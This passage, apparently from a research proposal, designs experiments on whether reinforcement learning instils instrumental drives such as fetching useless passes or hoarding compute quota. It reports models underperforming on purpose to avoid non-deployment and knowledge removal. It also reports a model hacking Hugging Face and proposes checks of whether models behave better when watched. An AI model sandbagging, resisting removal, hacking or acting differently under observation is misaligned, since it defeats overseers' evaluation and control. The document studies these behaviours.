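| Training creates the drive whatever the agent knew before | Appears after training | Appears after training | Appears after training |
| Pretrained knowledge prevents the mistake | Appears after training | Absent | Appears, and stops once the prompt explains what a dax does |
| The habit comes from pretraining | Absent | Present before training | Absent |

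The two words are equally meaningless to a network without pretraining, so a difference between their effects on such a network would suggest a fault in the experiment. The aim is to test whether the choice of word matters more for pretrained networks. Comparing two differences takes about twice as many runs as measuring one, so each of the four groups has 20 runs. This design ranks second because the result in the first row of the table could come from repeated reward or from the lack of a penalty.

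The two kinds of network will also learn at different speeds, which can affect the detours they take. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) studied "thought actions", which earn no reward and change nothing outside the agent. They prove that an optimal agent never takes one. In their ten-state example, though, the agent starts with a bad policy in one internal state and a good policy in another. It first learns to switch internal states before moving, and drops the detour everywhere only after ten rounds of improvement. A detour can therefore reflect the agent's starting point and how far its training has progressed. The fair comparison is between blank and pretrained agents that complete the same share of ordinary goals, even if one needs much more training to reach that level.

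### Words, codes and reward only

Next, researchers could give the same goals to three groups of copies of the same pretrained model. The first group would be given each goal as a sentence, and the second as an arbitrary code that always stands for that goal. The third would get no statement of the goal and would have to learn it from rewards.

The third group should keep one goal for, say, ten episodes in a row, with its earlier rewards in view, and the tests should count only the last few episodes. If the goal changed in every episode, fetching the pass would be a sensible precaution, because any episode might require it.

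The codes group could also fail for the uninteresting reason that it can't yet read the codes. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) suggests a remedy. The part of its network that reads temporal-logic formulas, such as "avoid this until you have done that", first trained for 10 million frames in a simple practice world. The agent then trained for 20 million frames in a world like Minecraft, and it did best when the formula reader stayed frozen. The codes group could likewise first learn to read the codes in separate practice.

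If drives come from confusion about the goal, they should be weakest with sentences and strongest with reward only. If they come from the lack of a penalty, they should be about equally strong in all three groups, because p and c are the same in each. If they are a habit picked up from text, they might be strongest with sentences, since a sentence about locked cellars resembles the games and stories the model has read.

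### Length and exposure

Shah and colleagues' long episodes removed the drive for shields, but they also gave the agents more time without monsters. A better experiment would vary episode length and time without monsters separately, using episodes of 20 or 100 turns.

Some short episodes can begin with the gate already open, which makes any pass useless. In long episodes, the gate can lock again after each use and use up the pass, so that no useless passes are left over. Where useless passes occur, they should be available for the same share of turns, perhaps 40%, in short and long episodes.

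If each group trains for 100,000 turns, the short-episode agents complete 5,000 episodes but the long-episode agents complete only 1,000, so they receive a fifth as many final rewards. Two more groups should therefore train on 5,000 long episodes, one with useless passes and one without. These two groups would use most of the experiment's compute.

If only experience with useless passes matters, the drive should be weak wherever those passes occur, in both short and long episodes. If spreading one reward over many turns hides how much a detour hurts performance, agents in long episodes should keep more of the drive despite that experience, and the larger number of episodes should reduce it. Either result would help explain why training fails to remove a drive, but would be less informative about where the drive came from, so this design ranks below the first three.

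### Checkpoints of an open model

Some developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training, so most of the work for a checkpoint study is already done. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one such release. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another, for a model with 16 billion parameters (2.8 billion active per token), with checkpoints from pretraining, mid-training, long-context training, imitation of examples, DPO and reinforcement learning. Researchers could run the pass tests on each checkpoint and look for the stage where detours appear.

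A habit learned from text should be present by the end of pretraining. A trait of the Assistant character should appear with imitation or DPO. A drive that reinforcement learning creates should appear only at the last stage. A mistake should become rarer as the model gets more competent.

*How2Everything* (2026) is a precedent for following one measure through a model's development. It scores the how-to instructions that OLMo checkpoints generate. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 10.4 at the end of pretraining, 22.3 after mid-training and 27.4 after post-training. More than two thirds of the improvement after pretraining came during mid-training, so a comparison of only the last two checkpoints would have missed it.

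The "before" checkpoint may have to come from earlier in training than expected. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a model called ROME was first trained to act as an agent during continued pretraining, with demonstrations of tool use and whole software tasks. But very early checkpoints can't fetch a pass even when they need one, so the tests should include only checkpoints that can.

Testing seven checkpoints with 765 episodes each, plus the same number for the never-useful object, would take 10,710 episodes and cost about $1,100, assuming ten cents per episode. But a published series of checkpoints comes from a single training run, and testing it on more episodes doesn't change that. To say anything about reinforcement learning in general, researchers would have to start about ten new runs of agentic training from the last checkpoint before that training began, at an assumed $1,000 each.

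### Predictions registered in advance

The last experiment would test the whole inference from mazes to language models. Researchers would use small environments to fit a rule that predicts the strength of a drive from p, c and the agent's training history, much as Brown and Young predicted preferences for coloured shapes. The researchers would then publish the rule's predictions for language models that nobody has trained yet.

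Allchin's study shows why the predictions have to come first. In each puzzle, the agent steers a hidden machine that changes state with every symbol it receives, and chance picks some of the symbols. A score for how much control the agent has, combined with one structural property of the machine, perfectly ranked the 15 original puzzles by difficulty. On 153 new machines, the structural property still worked fairly well, since networks failed to learn the hidden state in 86 of the 103 cases it flagged. The control score did not, because networks failed on 30 of the 38 flagged machines that it marked as easy.

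In language models, the rule should be tested against a simple alternative, which is that each model will keep the rate of detours it had before training. The test could use 12 training conditions, with three runs of each. If the two predictions were equally good, the rule would come closer to the measured rate in at least 10 of the 12 conditions only about 2% of the time. Adding conditions would be more informative than adding runs of each, because the question is how widely the rule applies.

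If the rule predicted successfully, that would be the best evidence yet that we can learn something about language models from small environments. This experiment ranks last only because we wouldn't know why the rule succeeded or failed. A rule can predict well for the wrong reason, and a failure could come from pretraining, the format of the goals or a badly fitted rule.

### When finding no drive means nothing

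Allchin also adapted his puzzles for language models, and his results suggest that any experiment involving training could fail because the model doesn't learn the task. He described each step in text to Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and replaced the symbols with arbitrary words so that the models couldn't recognize the puzzle. On one counting task, reward didn't trend upward over 300 rounds of PPO in any of three runs. Two runs ended at 53% of the best possible success rate, about where they had started, and the third ended at 27%.

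On another counting task, five of six runs reached roughly the best possible score, and the sixth never improved. Four of the five then collapsed to below random play, and the other fell back to its earlier plateau.

Models that haven't learned the task might well show no drive when tested at the end of training. That wouldn't be evidence against the idea that training creates drives, because training had little successful behaviour to reinforce. So an agent should count as trained only if it reliably fetches the pass when it needs one and reaches most of its goals. Researchers should set this standard in advance and report how many runs fail it, because leaving out failed runs can create a false difference between two groups or hide a real one.

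Allchin took two other precautions that the pass experiments should include. He ran PPO on an easier task, where reward did rise, which showed that the software worked. In the second batch of runs on the harder task, he saved a copy of the model every 15 rounds so he could examine it at its peak as well as after the collapse.

### Environments that reveal motives

Tests of language models can also go wrong when training has succeeded. Kroiz and colleagues (2026), in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, offer five rules drawn from more than 20 environments they built. The behaviour should have several plausible causes and shouldn't be predictable from the model's known tendencies. The user's wishes should be clear. The environment shouldn't nudge the model towards the behaviour, and the situation should be realistic.

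Their main example shows how much the third rule matters. DeepSeek R1 read in a document that if it scored above 50% on an arithmetic test, it wouldn't be deployed and would have some of its knowledge removed. Another sentence said that the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and R1's reasoning often concluded that they wanted a low score. R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, which looks like self-preservation, but two ways of clarifying what the developers wanted lowered that rate to 6.5% and 4.2%, even though a high score still had the same consequences. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to zero.

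Kroiz and colleagues give a quick check for each rule. For nudges, they ask whether the environment gives the model both a bad action and a reason to take it. The gridworld prompt that explained keys and doors in mazes without a door comes close to failing this check. In the pass experiments, the instructions should describe the pass in the same words whether or not the gate is open.

The first two rules are meant for practice in working out motives, which benefits from puzzles with many possible answers. They suit a controlled experiment less well, because an experimenter wants explanations that predict different results, as in the tables above. Kroiz and colleagues expect the other three rules to be the most useful elsewhere.

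Realism is hard to combine with control, because a model in a toy world might treat a pass lying in a side room as a puzzle piece it is supposed to pick up. One compromise is to train the model in the toy world and then run fewer tests in an ordinary setting, such as a software task with a spare server. If the drive appears only in the toy world, the result is evidence about how models play games.

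### What internal measurements could add

When an agent confirms that the pass is useless and fetches it anyway, a probe could help show whether the agent is mistaken about the pass's usefulness or pursues it as an end in itself. Researchers would train the probe on episodes in which the agent behaves sensibly, to predict from the model's activations whether the pass is useful for the current goal. They would then apply it to episodes in which the agent fetches a useless pass. If the probe classifies the pass as useful in those episodes, the agent is probably mistaken; if not, the detour needs another explanation.

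Researchers can learn little about what training did from a probe's high accuracy afterward unless they compare it with the probe's accuracy on the starting model. In Allchin's second counting task, a probe could already read the hidden state from the 3-billion-parameter model before any reinforcement learning, with 87% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing.

A model can also hold information without acting on it. After one of the collapses, the probe still identified the hidden state 78% of the time, while the model earned 6% of the best possible reward. To find out whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to change that information inside the model. Allchin edited the activations of small networks so that they encoded a different state. In five runs on one puzzle, the network switched to the matching action in between 4% and 47% of cases, compared with 4%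 to 7% for random edits of the same size. So identically trained networks can differ in whether they use the information. The equivalent experiment in the pass world would be to edit the activations so that they encode "useless" instead of "useful" and see whether the detour stops.

Probes may give little warning of what an agent is about to do. Arghal and colleagues correctly predicted GPT-OSS-20B's next move from its activations 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but predicted the next five moves correctly in only about 7% of cases.

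Researchers who train with PPO can make a simpler measurement by checking whether the critic's estimate of future reward jumps when the agent picks up a pass that opens nothing. A jump would suggest that training had turned the pass from a means into an end, which nobody has yet observed in a language model. It wouldn't settle the matter, because the actor may not pursue what the critic values, as happened in CoinRun.

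### What only developers can run

Outside researchers can afford to run all six designs, but only on small or open models. They depend on developers to run them on frontier models. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it had three people at OpenAI for a total of six days, which was enough time to read transcripts but not to retrain any models.

*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes experiments for researchers with unrestricted access. In one, researchers would tell the model that they are watching closely and see whether it behaves better, which would suggest that it knows they object to its behavior. In another, they would train copies of the model on invented documents, for example about a law under which a model that hacks a company faces investigation and possible deletion, to test whether it cares about the consequences.

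The same technique could test for a residual drive. A developer could train one copy of a model on documents that say unused computing quota expires at the end of each job, and another on documents that say it carries over. If the model requests quota because it expects to use it later, the first copy should request less than the second. If it values quota for its own sake or requests it out of habit, the two copies should request nearly the same amount.

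Developers could also run the first design at full scale. They have the checkpoints from just before agentic training and the logs needed to estimate p and c for quota, file access or running time. They could train several copies of one checkpoint as usual and several more with a small penalty for resources left unused after a job, then give both groups jobs where extra resources are useless. Each copy would be expensive to train, so there might be only two or three of each kind. With three of each and the same invented spread of 15 points, the earlier formula puts the smallest reliably detectable difference at about 34 points, and the correction for small samples would raise it further.
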